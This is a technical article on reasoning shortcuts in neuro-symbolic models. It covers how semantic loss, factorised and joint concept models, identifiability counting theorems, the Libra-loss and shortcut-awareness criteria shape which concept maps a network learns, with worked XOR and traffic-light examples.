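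Their larger experiments measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of winner-take-all. On image classification with an 18-block residual network, accuracy under the standard loss fell as the researchers added more wrong answers to each set or repeated the same wrong answers more often. One would expect this if the network commits to an answer it favours early in training. But the effect is not always harmful. On five real datasets, each with a linear and a three-layer model, the standard loss gave lower accuracy than the alternative that Zombori and colleagues propose in eight of ten comparisons, but higher accuracy in the other two, by about five percentage points.

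### Factorised models

In a factorised model, the network outputs one score per yes-or-no concept, and the sigmoid function turns each score into a probability. For XOR with label 1, let a and b again be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1, so that P = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). One step changes the two scores by

- first digit: λ · (1 − 2b) · a(1 − a)/P
- second digit: λ · (1 − 2a) · b(1 − b)/P

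The direction each digit moves depends only on the other digit. If the second digit is more likely to be 0, the first moves towards 1, and if the second is more likely to be 1, the first moves towards 0.

Both changes are zero at a = b = 1/2, where the loss is log 2. To see what kind of point this is, write a = 1/2 + s and b = 1/2 + t. The loss is then

log 2 − log(1 − 4st)

This is above log 2 when s and t have the same sign and below it when their signs differ. The point is therefore a saddle, the lowest point on the line a = b and the highest on the line a + b = 1.

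A model that starts on the line a = b stays on it and ends at the saddle. From any other starting point, gradient descent with small steps ends at a corner. The two digits have symmetric roles, so no path can cross the line a = b, and the digit that starts with the higher probability of being a 1 ends up as the 1. From (0.6, 0.45), the first probability rises and the second falls until the model reaches (1, 0). From (0.4, 0.2), both probabilities rise at first, but the first passes 1/2 while the second is still below it, and the second then falls towards 0.

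A network with a per-object encoder applies the same weights to every image, so it learns one way of labeling the digits for the whole dataset, and which one it learns depends on the random initialization. When van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network on XOR images 20 times for their 2025 paper, it swapped 0 and 1 in 11 of the runs.

In XOR, a factorised model can reach zero loss only by being certain, so training only selects the corner. The traffic light better separates the effect of training from that of the model's form, because a factorised model can have zero loss with the red lamp off and the green lamp undecided. With r and g as before, one gradient step lowers the red score by λ · rg(1 − r)/(1 − rg) and the green score by λ · rg(1 − g)/(1 − rg). The score of the lamp that is less likely to be on falls more, so the gap between the scores widens. If r = 0.75 and g = 0.93,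 the red score falls more than three times as much as the green.

The green score keeps falling even when the red lamp is nearly off. From then on, r · g shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, and the sum of these small changes grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of training time. If training continued forever, every run would converge to both lamps off. Training thus slowly removes the uncertainty about the green lamp, even though a factorised model could keep that uncertainty at zero loss.

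### A simulation with two lamps

Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) simulated both kinds of model on the traffic light rule, without images. The factorised model had two adjustable numbers, one per lamp, and the joint model had four, one per lamp state. Every run started with a probability of 0.7 on the forbidden state "both on" and took 10,000 steps of gradient descent on the semantic loss, with a learning rate of 0.1.

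The factorised runs ended on the two edges where r = 0 or g = 0, as the implicant theorem requires. The joint runs ended at many different points in the triangle of admissible beliefs, but clustered near its corners. They clustered there because P is 0.3 at the start, which makes the shared factor in the update 2.33, so the most probable state quickly extends its lead. The factor later falls close to zero, so most runs stop before reaching a corner.

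Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a joint model does not by itself ensure *calibration*, meaning that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The result of training the joint model depended on its initial probabilities, because the loss contained no information about which lamp was on.

### Objectives that counter the bias

**Entropy.** One remedy is to reward the model for high entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Van Krieken and colleagues repeated the simulation with the objective

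(1 − α) · (semantic loss) − α · H

where H stands for the entropy over admissible states and α sets its weight. An earlier method, neuro-symbolic entropy regularisation, has the opposite aim and minimises entropy to make predictions sharper.

The paper prints H as one third of the sum of the three admissible probabilities. This cannot be the formula behind the results, because it equals P/3 however the model divides P among the three states. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities fits the reported numbers. For a given P, this average is highest when all three states are equally likely.

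With α = 0.1, all factorised runs converged to the same point, which gives the forbidden state a probability of 0.023. Minimising the corrected objective by hand gives the same value, at r = g = 0.152. The Shannon entropy of the distribution conditioned on the rule would give 0.021. At the point the runs reached, the model puts 72% on "neither lamp is on" and 13% on each of the single-lamp states. A factorised model cannot represent the uniform belief, so training leads to a compromise that sometimes breaks the rule and still strongly favours one state.

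The joint model came close to the uniform belief with α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, its runs spread almost evenly over the triangle, close to the result of conditioning the initial beliefs on the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues warn that such a weight would be extremely hard to find in practice. The even spread at 0.01 also depends on when training stops, because the corrected objective has its minimum at the uniform belief for every positive α.

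**A uniform target.** The average of logarithms can also replace the semantic loss altogether. *Semantic Objective Functions* (2024) proposes turning a logical formula into a probability distribution and adding the model's distance from that distribution to the training loss. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues use a version of this idea whose target is uniform over the N admissible vectors. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

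−(1/N) · Σ log(N · p(c | x)), summed over the admissible c

It is zero only when every admissible vector has probability 1/N. A gradient step changes the score of an admissible vector by λ(1/N − p_m), so the score rises if p_m is below 1/N and falls if it is above. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a joint network with this loss on XOR images, and it learned to give each of the two admissible pairs a probability of one half.

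The drawback is that the target stays uniform even when the rest of the data shows which vector is correct. A model that puts all its probability on that vector has an infinite loss, because every other admissible vector then has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In experiments by Zombori and colleagues, a loss with the same optimum did well on synthetic data but did clearly worse than most alternatives on real images, where a network benefits from using what it has learned.

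For a factorised XOR model, the uniform target removes the label from the loss. With label 1, the admissible vectors have probabilities a(1 − b) and b(1 − a). With label 0, they have probabilities ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). The sum of the two logarithms is the same in both cases:

log a + log(1 − a) + log b + log(1 − b)

Each digit contributes a separate term, which is greatest at 1/2, so the loss has a single minimum at a = b = 1/2, whatever the images and the label. Van Krieken and colleagues observed this in training, where the factorised network learned nothing beyond its initial state. More generally, a factorised model minimises this loss by matching how often each concept is on among the admissible vectors. For the traffic light, that means r = g = 1/3, which gives "both on" a probability of 1/9.

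**Preserving the ratios.** Zombori and colleagues aimed for a loss that raises P without changing the ratios between admissible answers. They call it the Libra-loss, and for N admissible answers it is

log(1 − P) − (1/N) · Σ log p_m, summed over the admissible m

Its gradient raises every admissible score by the same amount, λ/N, at every step. They proved that it is essentially the only loss with this property for softmax regression, provided the loss depends only on the admissible probabilities and treats them all alike. The table below shows how one step with learning rate 1 changes the scores in the earlier example.

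| Vector | Probability | Semantic loss | Uniform target | Libra-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First admissible | 0.4 | +0.17 | −0.07 | +0.33 |
| Second admissible | 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Third admissible | 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.23 | +0.33 |
| Inadmissible | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

Training is much faster with the Libra-loss because the step does not shrink as P approaches 1. In the problem with three outputs, softmax regression needed 14 steps with the Libra-loss and between 8,374 and 9,906 with the standard loss. The constant step also led to overfitting on real images, so Zombori and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 − P to make it shrink as the model fits an example.

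The Libra-loss kept its advantage in larger networks. In one experiment, transformers learned to write rules that derive given facts from a database, where several rules can derive the same fact. On one of the harder variants, the network trained with the Libra-loss gave acceptable rules a total probability of 0.93, compared with 0.32 for the standard loss. However, Zombori points out in the lecture slides *Learning With Constraints* that the ratios stay only approximately constant in networks with hidden layers.

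The Libra-loss keeps the ratios constant, so it also preserves any preference that the random initialization created. In the example, the admissible vectors would stay in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1 unless other training examples changed it. Without such examples, the final probabilities are no better justified than the initial ones.

It does not help a factorised model with XOR either. Let u and v be the scores of the two digits, with label 1. The Libra-loss then simplifies to

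log(e^((u + v)/2) + e^(−(u + v)/2))

which depends only on the sum u + v. Its minimum is log 2, and the model reaches it everywhere on the line a + b = 1, from the saddle to the corners. Training moves the model to this line and leaves it there, with a label probability that may be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. The odds between (1, 0) and (0, 1) are e^(u − v), and the Libra-loss keeps them fixed. A factorised model can become certain of the label only if these odds go to zero or infinity.

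## What identifiability proofs that count deterministic concept maps establish

Gradient descent selects among concept assignments only if the data allow more than one. Concepts are *identifiable* if every model that fits unlimited training data perfectly must have learned the correct ones. Most identifiability proofs in this area count deterministic concept maps, which assign one predicted concept vector to each true one. If only the correct map yields every training label, the concepts are identifiable. However, applying this count to models that spread probability over several predictions for the same true concept vector requires further results.

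### The counting theorem

In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under invertibility and determinism, the number of deterministic optima is the number of concept maps α that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data

where β is the knowledge, as before. The correct map, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, so the count is at least one. Every other map that satisfies it is a shortcut.

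Suppose the training data contain every concept vector and the network can learn any map. If a label has N admissible vectors, a deterministic map can send each of them to any of the N without changing the label, which gives Nᴺ possibilities for that label. The total count is the product of these numbers over all labels.

In XOR with two digits, each label has two admissible vectors, so 2² · 2² = 16 of the 256 possible maps give the correct label for every input. One of these maps identifies the digits correctly, and another swaps 0 and 1 in both digits. A third sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), and sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the model predicts 0 for the first digit in every image.

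A per-object encoder with shared weights can read the digits in only four ways, because it assigns one value to the image of a 0 and one to the image of a 1. If it assigned the same value to both, it would predict that the digits always match. Only the correct reading and the swap remain, so the count is 2. The count would also be 2 with separate encoders for the two positions, because swapping the values in only one position would reverse every label.

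The independence assumption alone does not remove any of the 16 maps, because a factorised network that receives both images can output any single vector with certainty. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview uses "factorized" differently, for maps that treat each digit separately. This restricts what each part of the network receives, not how the outputs depend on each other.

| Task, with every concept vector in the data | Network sees the whole input | Per-object encoder, shared weights |
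|---|---|---|
| XOR, two digits | 16 | 2 |
| Parity of three digits | 65,536 | 1 |
| MNIST addition | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |
| "Stop" if and only if red light or pedestrian | 27 | not applicable |

The driving rule has no entry in the last column because a street scene cannot be divided in advance into one part per concept. For the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, the 2023 paper finds more than 10⁹⁰⁰ maps, even though it counts the concepts for going ahead, turning left and turning right separately.

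The overview subtracts the correct map and so reports 15 shortcuts and 1 shortcut for XOR. (It adds that a task has shortcuts when this number is greater than 1, but one is enough, as the swapped digits show.)

Missing data can raise the count even for a per-object encoder. In one benchmark of the 2023 study, MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set has only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, and none of them combines an even digit with an odd one. The even digits appear in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 8 as t, these sums force it to read 4 as 12 − t, 6 as t − 2, 0 as 8 − t and 2 as 10 − t. All five readings are digits only if t is between 3 and 8, which leaves six solutions. The odd digits also have six, so the count is 36. (The paper gives 49, but its own equations have only 36 solutions.)

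### Mixtures of concept maps

In Proposition 3, Marconato and colleagues link the count of deterministic concept maps to models that spread their probability. The proposition applies to systems that add up the probabilities of concept vectors, such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss.

Every mixture of deterministic optima is also an optimum. The probability of a label is a sum over concept vectors, so it is linear in the concept distribution. If two distributions both give the correct label probability 1, any weighted average of them does too. Two or more deterministic optima therefore imply infinitely many optima, at least for a model that can represent the averages.

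Its second part is the converse, that under invertibility and determinism every optimum is a mixture of deterministic ones. An optimal model can give probability only to admissible vectors, since any other vector would take probability away from the correct label. Drawing one vector for each true concept vector, using the model's own probabilities, therefore gives a concept map that yields every correct label. The map's weight in the mixture is the probability of drawing it.

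In XOR, an optimal joint model can split its probability between the two admissible vectors in any proportion, separately for each of the four true vectors. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe these proportions, so the optima form a four-dimensional cube whose corners are the 16 deterministic maps. In MNIST addition, the corresponding set has 570 dimensions.

The weights in a mixture of deterministic maps are not unique. Suppose a model for XOR always assigns probability one half to each admissible concept vector. This model is an equal mixture of all 16 maps, but also of just two, the correct map and the swap. Both mixtures produce the same outputs, so one cannot infer from them which maps have nonzero weight.

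Marconato and colleagues note that one of these mixtures is a solution for a factorised model only if the mixture is itself factorised. By the implicant theorem, this leaves only the two ends of the range for any one XOR image. For the label "stop" under the driving rule, a factorised model can still mix "only red light" with "both", but not with "only pedestrian".

The result also depends on how the system reasons. Logic Tensor Networks, a fuzzy-logic system that uses the product version of "or" in the 2023 study, share all deterministic optima with DeepProbLog, but not the mixtures. If a model puts probability one half on "only red light" and one half on "only pedestrian", each concept has probability 1/2. The fuzzy "or" then gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.75, although every vector with positive probability implies "stop". The formula uses only the separate probabilities of the two concepts,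 so it ignores the dependence between them. Such a system can't benefit from a joint concept distribution unless its reasoning step changes too.

### What follows from the count

Every optimum is a mixture of the counted maps, so if the count is one, that map is the only optimum. A model that fits the labels perfectly then predicts the correct concepts with certainty. This holds for both factorised and joint models, so a joint model's ability to express dependence gives it no advantage on the training distribution. The conclusion requires both assumptions and a perfect or near-perfect fit.

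The 2023 study includes a small test of this. The training set had only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and each network read the digits one at a time. If the labels are sums, two maps are valid, the correct one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Over ten runs, a network trained with the semantic loss had an average F1 score of 99.5 for the sums and 0.0 for the digits, so it appears to have learned the wrong map every time. If the labels are products, the digit 2 can have any value, because it only appears multiplied by 0. Networks trained with the semantic loss or with Logic Tensor Networks never read the 2 correctly.

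Only the correct concept map yields both the sums and the products. When the researchers trained on both, the digit scores rose to 99.8 for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, and to 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog reached this score with a factorised model, so the independence assumption did no harm once the data determined the concepts.

A count greater than one does not determine which map a network will learn. In MNIST addition with a network that sees both images at once, only one of about 5 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps is correct, so training that picked maps at random would almost certainly never find it. But among the models in the 2023 study that fitted the labels almost perfectly, about one in six of those trained with the semantic loss avoided shortcuts, as did one of the 30 DeepProbLog models. Networks tend to treat similar images alike, and most of these maps would require them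 to read the same digit differently depending on its neighbour. By contrast, in the small test with sums, half of the valid maps were correct, but training produced the wrong map every time.

The count also does not determine how confident the model will be. With a count of 2, a joint model could reach zero loss while certain of the correct map, certain of the wrong one, or undecided between them. Which of these it learns depends on the initial weights and any additional training objective.

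### Certain about each image but inconsistent between images

The theorem counts maps from true concepts to predicted concepts, but a network maps images to predicted concepts, and it may predict different concepts for images that share the same true concepts. For example, it could read the XOR pair (0, 1) correctly when the handwriting slants left, and as (1, 0) when it slants right. It would be certain about every image and get every label right, but no single concept map would describe it.

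The proofs average the network's output over all images with the same true concepts. If half of the images slant each way, the average for (0, 1) is one half on (0, 1) and one half on (1, 0). A joint model that gives each pair probability one half on every such image has the same average. The count excludes both models, but Proposition 3 includes them as a mixture.

Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper justifies the averaging by first showing that a network fits the labels perfectly if and only if its averaged version does. If the network gave the correct label a probability below 1 on a non-negligible share of the images, the average would also be below 1. The lemma also shows that each deterministic concept map corresponds to exactly one network on the training images, apart from exceptions of probability zero, because the average can put all its probability on one vector only if the network puts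 all its probability on that vector for practically every image. The theorem therefore counts networks that are both certain and consistent.

This correspondence does not hold for mixtures, because many different networks can have the same average. The overview illustrates this with a diagram in which a whole region of networks maps to one mixture. This matters for the independence debate because factorisation restricts a model on each image separately, so a factorised network can still produce any averaged mixture by varying its answer between images. A researcher who compares only true and predicted concepts over a whole dataset would see the same 50–50 confusion for a network that gives every answer with full confidence as for one that always splits its probability evenly.

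The 2023 paper describes style by a list of real numbers, and the image changes smoothly with them. A neural network is normally a continuous function of the image. Suppose a factorised network switches from (0, 1) to (1, 0) as the handwriting tilts gradually from left to right. It must then cross the line where both digits are equally likely to be 1, and there the loss is at least log 2. So if every style occurs, a continuous factorised network with exactly zero loss on XOR cannot switch, and the 16 consistent maps are its only solutions. In practice the switch can be abrupt and affect few training images, so it may add very little to the training loss. A joint model can make the same switch gradually at zero loss.

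### When the model also learns the rules

So far the knowledge has been fixed. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. These include concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts with one network and compute the label from them with a simple learned layer. Such a model can learn the wrong concepts and the wrong rule together. In one example, the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training set has no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then replace each digit by its parity and learn "first minus second" as the rule. It predicts every training label correctly but fails on the missing pairs, where the difference is −1.

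Learning the rules, rather than fixing them in advance, greatly increases the number of shortcuts. On a small version of this task, with per-object encoders and all digit pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 63 deterministic shortcuts when the rules were fixed and about 110,000 when they were learned. They did not count solutions that only rename or reorder the concepts and adjust the rules to match, because the data contains no names for the learned concepts.

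Their main theorem is that if this count is zero, no optimal model has a shortcut, including models that spread their probability. It requires invertibility, determinism and a third condition, which they call *extremality*. Write M(q) for the highest probability that the rule layer gives to any label when it receives the concept distribution q. Take two concept vectors c and c′ whose most likely labels differ. Extremality requires that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

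M(λ · c + (1 − λ) · c′) < max(M(c), M(c′))

The layer's confidence in its label must be lower for a mixture of two vectors that imply different labels than for whichever of the two gives the higher confidence alone. Systems that sum probabilities meet this condition. If c implies "stop" and c′ implies "go", the mixture gives "stop" probability λ and "go" probability 1 − λ, and both are below 1.

The proof supposes that the model mixes the correct map with a second map. Since the count is zero, the second map gives a wrong label for at least one true concept vector. The mixture can arise in two ways that have the same average, and the fit is imperfect in both. If the network is certain about each image but varies between images, some images get this wrong label. If it is undecided about individual images, extremality keeps the label probability below 1.

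The 2025 preprint states the theorem's condition with "less than or equal to", although its proof uses the strict inequality, as does the 2026 overview. A rule layer that uses only the most probable concept vector satisfies the weaker condition, because it always gives one label probability 1. With such a layer, a network that puts 0.6 on the correct vector and 0.4 on a wrong one would get every label right with probability 1, so an optimal model could be needlessly uncertain about the concepts even with a count of zero. The proof also considers only mixtures of two maps. This is enough for layers that add up probabilities, since they are linear, but other layers would have to meet a similar condition for mixtures of more than two maps.

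Extremality fails for some common layers, such as the Łukasiewicz "or" from fuzzy logic. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to "neither red light nor pedestrian" and 1/2 to "both" gives each concept probability 1/2. The Łukasiewicz "or" then gives the rule "red light or pedestrian" a truth value of min(1, 1/2 + 1/2) = 1, as if the model were certain that the car must stop.

It can also fail for a linear layer followed by a softmax. Suppose the layer gives three labels the scores (10, −10, 9) for c and (−10, 10, 9) for c′. The most likely labels are the first and the second, each with probability 0.73. An even mixture has the scores (0, 0, 9), which give the third label a probability above 0.999. The layer is more confident about the mixture than about either vector, and it predicts a label for the mixture that it predicts for neither vector.

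Bortolotti and colleagues proved that the condition holds if, for every concept vector, the top label's score is far enough above the others and the remaining scores are close enough together. In their test on a model trained on MNIST addition, 95% of pairs of concept vectors with different labels met the condition, and the largest violation among the rest raised the label probability by only about 0.001.

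The theorem's guarantee is weaker in practice for these models. On MNIST addition, which has no joint shortcuts by this count, a concept bottleneck model with a small entropy term in its objective learned both digits and rules almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.99 and 1.00. Without the entropy term, the label score was still 0.98, but the scores for digits and rules were only 0.74 and 0.37. A softmax cannot output a probability of exactly 1, so neither model reaches the exact optimum that the theorem assumes, and the model without the entropy term was further from it (its test loss was 0.26 instead of 0.11). The failure therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that a model with a high label score may not be close enough to the optimum for the guarantee to be reliable.

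Extremality restricts only mixtures of vectors with different labels, so it does not exclude an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0) in XOR, which both have the label 1. When the shortcut count is above zero, mixtures of correct and incorrect maps remain optimal.

### When the concepts do not determine the label

According to the third part of Proposition 3, tasks without determinism may have optima that are not mixtures of deterministic optima, and these may be the only optima.

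Suppose a task has a single concept, the colour of a traffic light. Red always leads to "stop", green always leads to "go", and amber leads to each half of the time. Each colour has different label frequencies, so only one deterministic concept map reproduces them, and the count is one. But a model that gives every amber light equal probability of being red or green would also predict "stop" half of the time for amber lights, and would fit the labels exactly as well as the correct model. This shortcut is a mixture of two deterministic maps, one that treats amber as red and one that treats it as green, and neither is optimal on its own.

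The amber example shows that a count of one deterministic map no longer identifies the concepts once determinism fails. The independence assumption does not cause this, because with only one concept a factorised model can represent the shortcut as well as a joint one.

The correct concepts may not be among the optima. In the version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues analyse, the reasoning step divides probability evenly among all labels that the knowledge allows for a concept vector. Suppose the driving rule is only a one-way implication, so that both "stop" and "go" are allowed on an empty road, and drivers in the training data stop there 75% of the time. A model that correctly puts all its probability on "neither red light nor pedestrian" then predicts "stop" with probability 0.5. It fits the data better if it puts half on "neither" and half on vectors that force the car to stop,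 since 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75. No single concept vector gives 0.75, so every optimum puts half of its probability on a red light or pedestrian that does not exist.

The overview rules out this last problem by assuming that the model's reasoning step matches the process that produced the labels. If invertibility also holds, the correct concepts are always an optimum. The amber shortcut can still occur under this assumption because the model's rule for amber is correct in that example.

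### When the input does not determine the concepts

Invertibility fails when an image does not contain enough information to tell which concepts are true. Suppose a smudged digit, equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, appears next to a clear 5. Over many such images, the sum is 8 half of the time and 13 the other half. A model that gives 3 probability one would give the label 13 probability zero, so its loss would be infinite. Only a model that gives each reading of the smudged digit probability one half minimises the loss. A factorised model can do this because the second digit is certain, which makes the two digits independent given the image.

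In their overview, Marconato and colleagues isolate this issue in a separate assumption. Their basic assumption lets each input have a distribution over true concept vectors, and a further assumption, extrapolability, requires that distribution to put all its probability on one vector. The counting theorem needs both. Without extrapolability, the averaged map of a perfect model is no longer the correct map α(g) = g. For example, when the true pair in the smudged images is (3, 5), the map gives probability one half to (8, 5). It therefore gives probability one half to the sum 13 when the true sum is 8, which violates the condition β(α(g)) = β(g), although the model fits the labels as well as any model can. The overview's definition of a "shortcut predictor" still works on such data because it compares the model directly with the true concept distribution for each input.

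When the view of a road is obstructed, concepts can be dependent even in the true distribution. Suppose a parked lorry hides a crossing and its traffic light, but the cars in the next lane have stopped and the label is "stop". There must be a red light, a pedestrian or both. Say the correct probabilities are 0.5 for only a red light, 0.4 for only a pedestrian and 0.1 for both. The rule is deterministic, so only the invertibility assumption fails.

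A joint model can represent this distribution with zero loss, but the label does not identify it, because every other way of dividing the probability among the same three vectors also has zero loss. Even if clear images establish what a red light and a pedestrian look like, they do not identify the distribution either, because a network flexible enough to learn any function could still treat the obstructed images differently.

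A factorised model cannot represent the distribution. The correct probability is 0.6 for a red light and 0.5 for a pedestrian. With these values, a factorised model gives "neither" a probability of 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2, so its loss is 0.22. To reach zero loss, it must become certain of one of the two concepts. It could become certain of the red light and give the pedestrian a low probability. An ambulance that relies on this model and is allowed to ignore red lights would then drive on, even though the chance of a pedestrian behind the lorry is one half.

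## When a factorised model can express doubt between concept maps

The ambulance drives on because its model is certain of something that neither the image nor the label establishes. Labelling the concepts is the most reliable way to rule out the wrong concept maps, but it is expensive. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) proposed in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* that, where wrong maps remain, the model should be confident only about the concepts that the data determine.

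They call a predictor *shortcut-aware* if it meets three requirements. It must be accurate and highly confident on concepts that no shortcut affects, and have low confidence on the others. It must predict the labels accurately despite the shortcuts. And it must not depend on expensive supervision, such as concept labels for every image. A shortcut-aware predictor still has a reasoning shortcut by the usual definition, but users can tell which concepts to distrust, and annotators can label those first.

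As an objective, this means choosing, among all models that fit the labels perfectly, the one with the highest conditional entropy H(C | G), where G is the true concept vector and C the predicted one. If the valid concept maps send a given true vector to N different predictions, the entropy of C for that vector is at most log N, and some weighting of the maps reaches this maximum. When all the maps give the same prediction, the entropy is zero under any weighting.

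### Calibration error

*Expected calibration error* measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to the value it predicts. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|, summed over all bins b

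where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The table applies this to four idealised models for XOR, on test data with as many 0s as 1s.

| Model | Label accuracy | Digit accuracy | Confidence in digits | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Map that swaps 0 and 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture of the two maps (joint model) | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
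| Probability 1/2 for every digit (factorised model) | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

The even mixture identifies digits correctly half the time, and its confidence is also one half, so its calibration error is zero. A model that commits to a single map has a calibration error of 0 or 1, and you can't tell which from its label predictions. On a variant of digit addition, Marconato and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.02 for DeepProbLog's labels and 0.69 for its digits.

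The factorised model in the last row has the same calibration error as the aware model, although it has learned nothing. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, observed this on a version of XOR whose concepts are the parities of two digits. A factorised model trained toward a uniform target had a calibration error of 0.016 and a label accuracy of 50%, while a model that averaged its own output over the swap had a calibration error of 0.013 and a label accuracy of 97%. Researchers usually compute calibration error for one concept at a time, so it does not measure whether the model represents the dependence between concepts. Only label accuracy separates the last two rows of the table, which is why awareness needs the second requirement as well as the first.

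The measure can also change sharply near a tie. A joint model that gives the swapped reading a probability of 0.51 on every pair predicts every digit wrongly with confidence 0.51, so its calibration error is 0.51, even though its probabilities are almost identical to those of the even mixture. In one of their tasks, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf count a tie between several values as partly correct, but this helps only when the tie is exact.

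### Two ways of misreading a hazard

The driving rule shows what a factorised model loses. Suppose the rule is in its "if and only if" form, and that training data and architecture have ruled out all but two concept maps. One labels every hazard as a red light and the other labels every hazard as a pedestrian. Both label clear roads and green lights correctly.

An even mixture of the two maps gives "only red light" and "only pedestrian" probability one half each whenever there is a hazard. Both readings lead to "stop", so the mixture predicts "stop" with certainty. It is also certain about green lights, on which the maps agree, and uncertain about the two concepts that the maps confuse. Marconato and colleagues want this behaviour.

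In this mixture, the red light and the pedestrian each have probability 1/2. A factorised model with the same two probabilities gives each of the four combinations 1/4, including "neither", so it gives "go" a probability of 1/4 even though there is a hazard. If the car sampled its action from these probabilities, it would drive on in one out of four such scenes. If it took the most probable action, it would always stop, correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.75. The problem grows with the number of hazards. With six interchangeable reasons to stop, each with probability 1/6, the factorised model gives "no reason" a probability of (5/6)⁶, or about one third.

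Training would move the factorised model away from this point. Its loss on each hazardous image is −log 0.75, or about 0.29, and raising both probabilities lowers it. This pushes the model toward reading every hazard as both a red light and a pedestrian. The mixture already has zero loss, so training does not push it in this direction.

### Confusion sets

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, by van Krieken and colleagues, gives the general theory. It starts from a set A of concept maps that all give the correct label for every training example. A mixture gives each map a weight that is the same for every image. The *confusion set* of a true concept vector contains every vector that some map in A sends it to. In the driving example, the confusion set of each hazardous state is {only red light, only pedestrian}, and the confusion set of the clear road contains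 only "neither".

They define two grades of awareness for a class of models. A class is *weakly* aware over A if it can represent at least one mixture in which every map in A has a weight strictly between 0 and 1. It is *completely* aware if it can represent the mixture for every choice of weights. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues instead apply the weaker condition to an individual predictor, taking A to be the maps that remain after all feasible countermeasures.

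The definitions require the mixture on each image, whereas the earlier objective, H(C | G), uses averaged outputs. A factorised XOR network that swaps its reading on half of the images therefore reaches the maximum of H(C | G), log 2, without being in doubt about any image. Its calibration error is 0.5, because it is fully confident and right half of the time. The ensemble objective in the 2024 paper also avoids this problem, since it measures entropy image by image.

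Van Krieken and colleagues make their result independent of any particular network by considering the most general factorised class, which contains every function from images to k probabilities, one per concept. If this class cannot represent a mixture, no factorised network can, however large.

### The two theorems

Theorem 7 gives a necessary condition for weak awareness:

*If the class of all factorised models is weakly aware over A, then every confusion set is exactly the cover of an implicant of the constraint for that label.*

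The proof starts from a mixture that gives every map positive weight, so its support is exactly the confusion set. Each map yields the correct label, so every vector in this set is admissible. If a factorised model represents the mixture, the implicant theorem applies, and the support is also the cover of the model's certain concepts. The confusion set therefore equals this cover.

The condition is not sufficient because the same weights must work for every true concept vector, and weights that make the mixture a product for one vector may not do so for another.

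Theorem 8 gives an exact condition for complete awareness:

*The class is completely aware over A if and only if every confusion set contains either one vector or two vectors that differ in exactly one concept.*

For the "only if" part, we can pick one map for each vector in the confusion set and give all other maps weight zero. The remaining weights can form any distribution over the set, so a completely aware class must represent all of these distributions. By Theorem 7, the set is a cover, and with f free concepts it has 2ᶠ vectors. An arbitrary distribution over them has 2ᶠ − 1 free parameters, but a factorised model has only f. These counts are equal only when f is 0 or 1. With two free concepts, no factorised model can put one half on (0, 0) and one half on (1, 1).

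For the "if" part, suppose the two vectors differ in one concept. The model sets the probability that this concept is 1 to the total weight of the maps that set it to 1, and gives the other concepts the values that both vectors share. The theorem limits the number of vectors in each confusion set but not the number of maps, although the paper paraphrases the condition as allowing at most one shortcut per concept. For example, if the label equals the first of two concepts, an unrestricted network has 16 valid maps, but every confusion set has only two vectors.

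### Rules that allow doubt and rules that do not

The table applies the theorems to XOR, the driving rule and the rule that depends only on the first concept. Driving vectors list the red light first and the pedestrian second.

| Rule and remaining maps | Confusion sets | Factorised model |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, correct map and swap | {(0, 1), (1, 0)} and {(0, 0), (1, 1)} | not even weakly aware |
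| Driving, two maps as above | {(1, 0), (0, 1)}; clear road alone | not even weakly aware |
| Driving, all 27 valid maps | {(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)}; clear road alone | not even weakly aware |
| Label equals the first concept | {(1, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 0), (0, 1)} | completely aware |

In XOR, the only implicants are complete vectors, so each cover contains one vector, while each confusion set contains two. The third row fails because the size of a cover is always a power of two and this set has three members.

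In the fourth row, let π be the weight of the correct map and 1 − π that of the map that flips the second concept. A factorised model represents the mixture by being certain of the first concept and giving the second the probability π of being 1 if it truly is 1, and 1 − π otherwise. (The paper prints π for both cases.)

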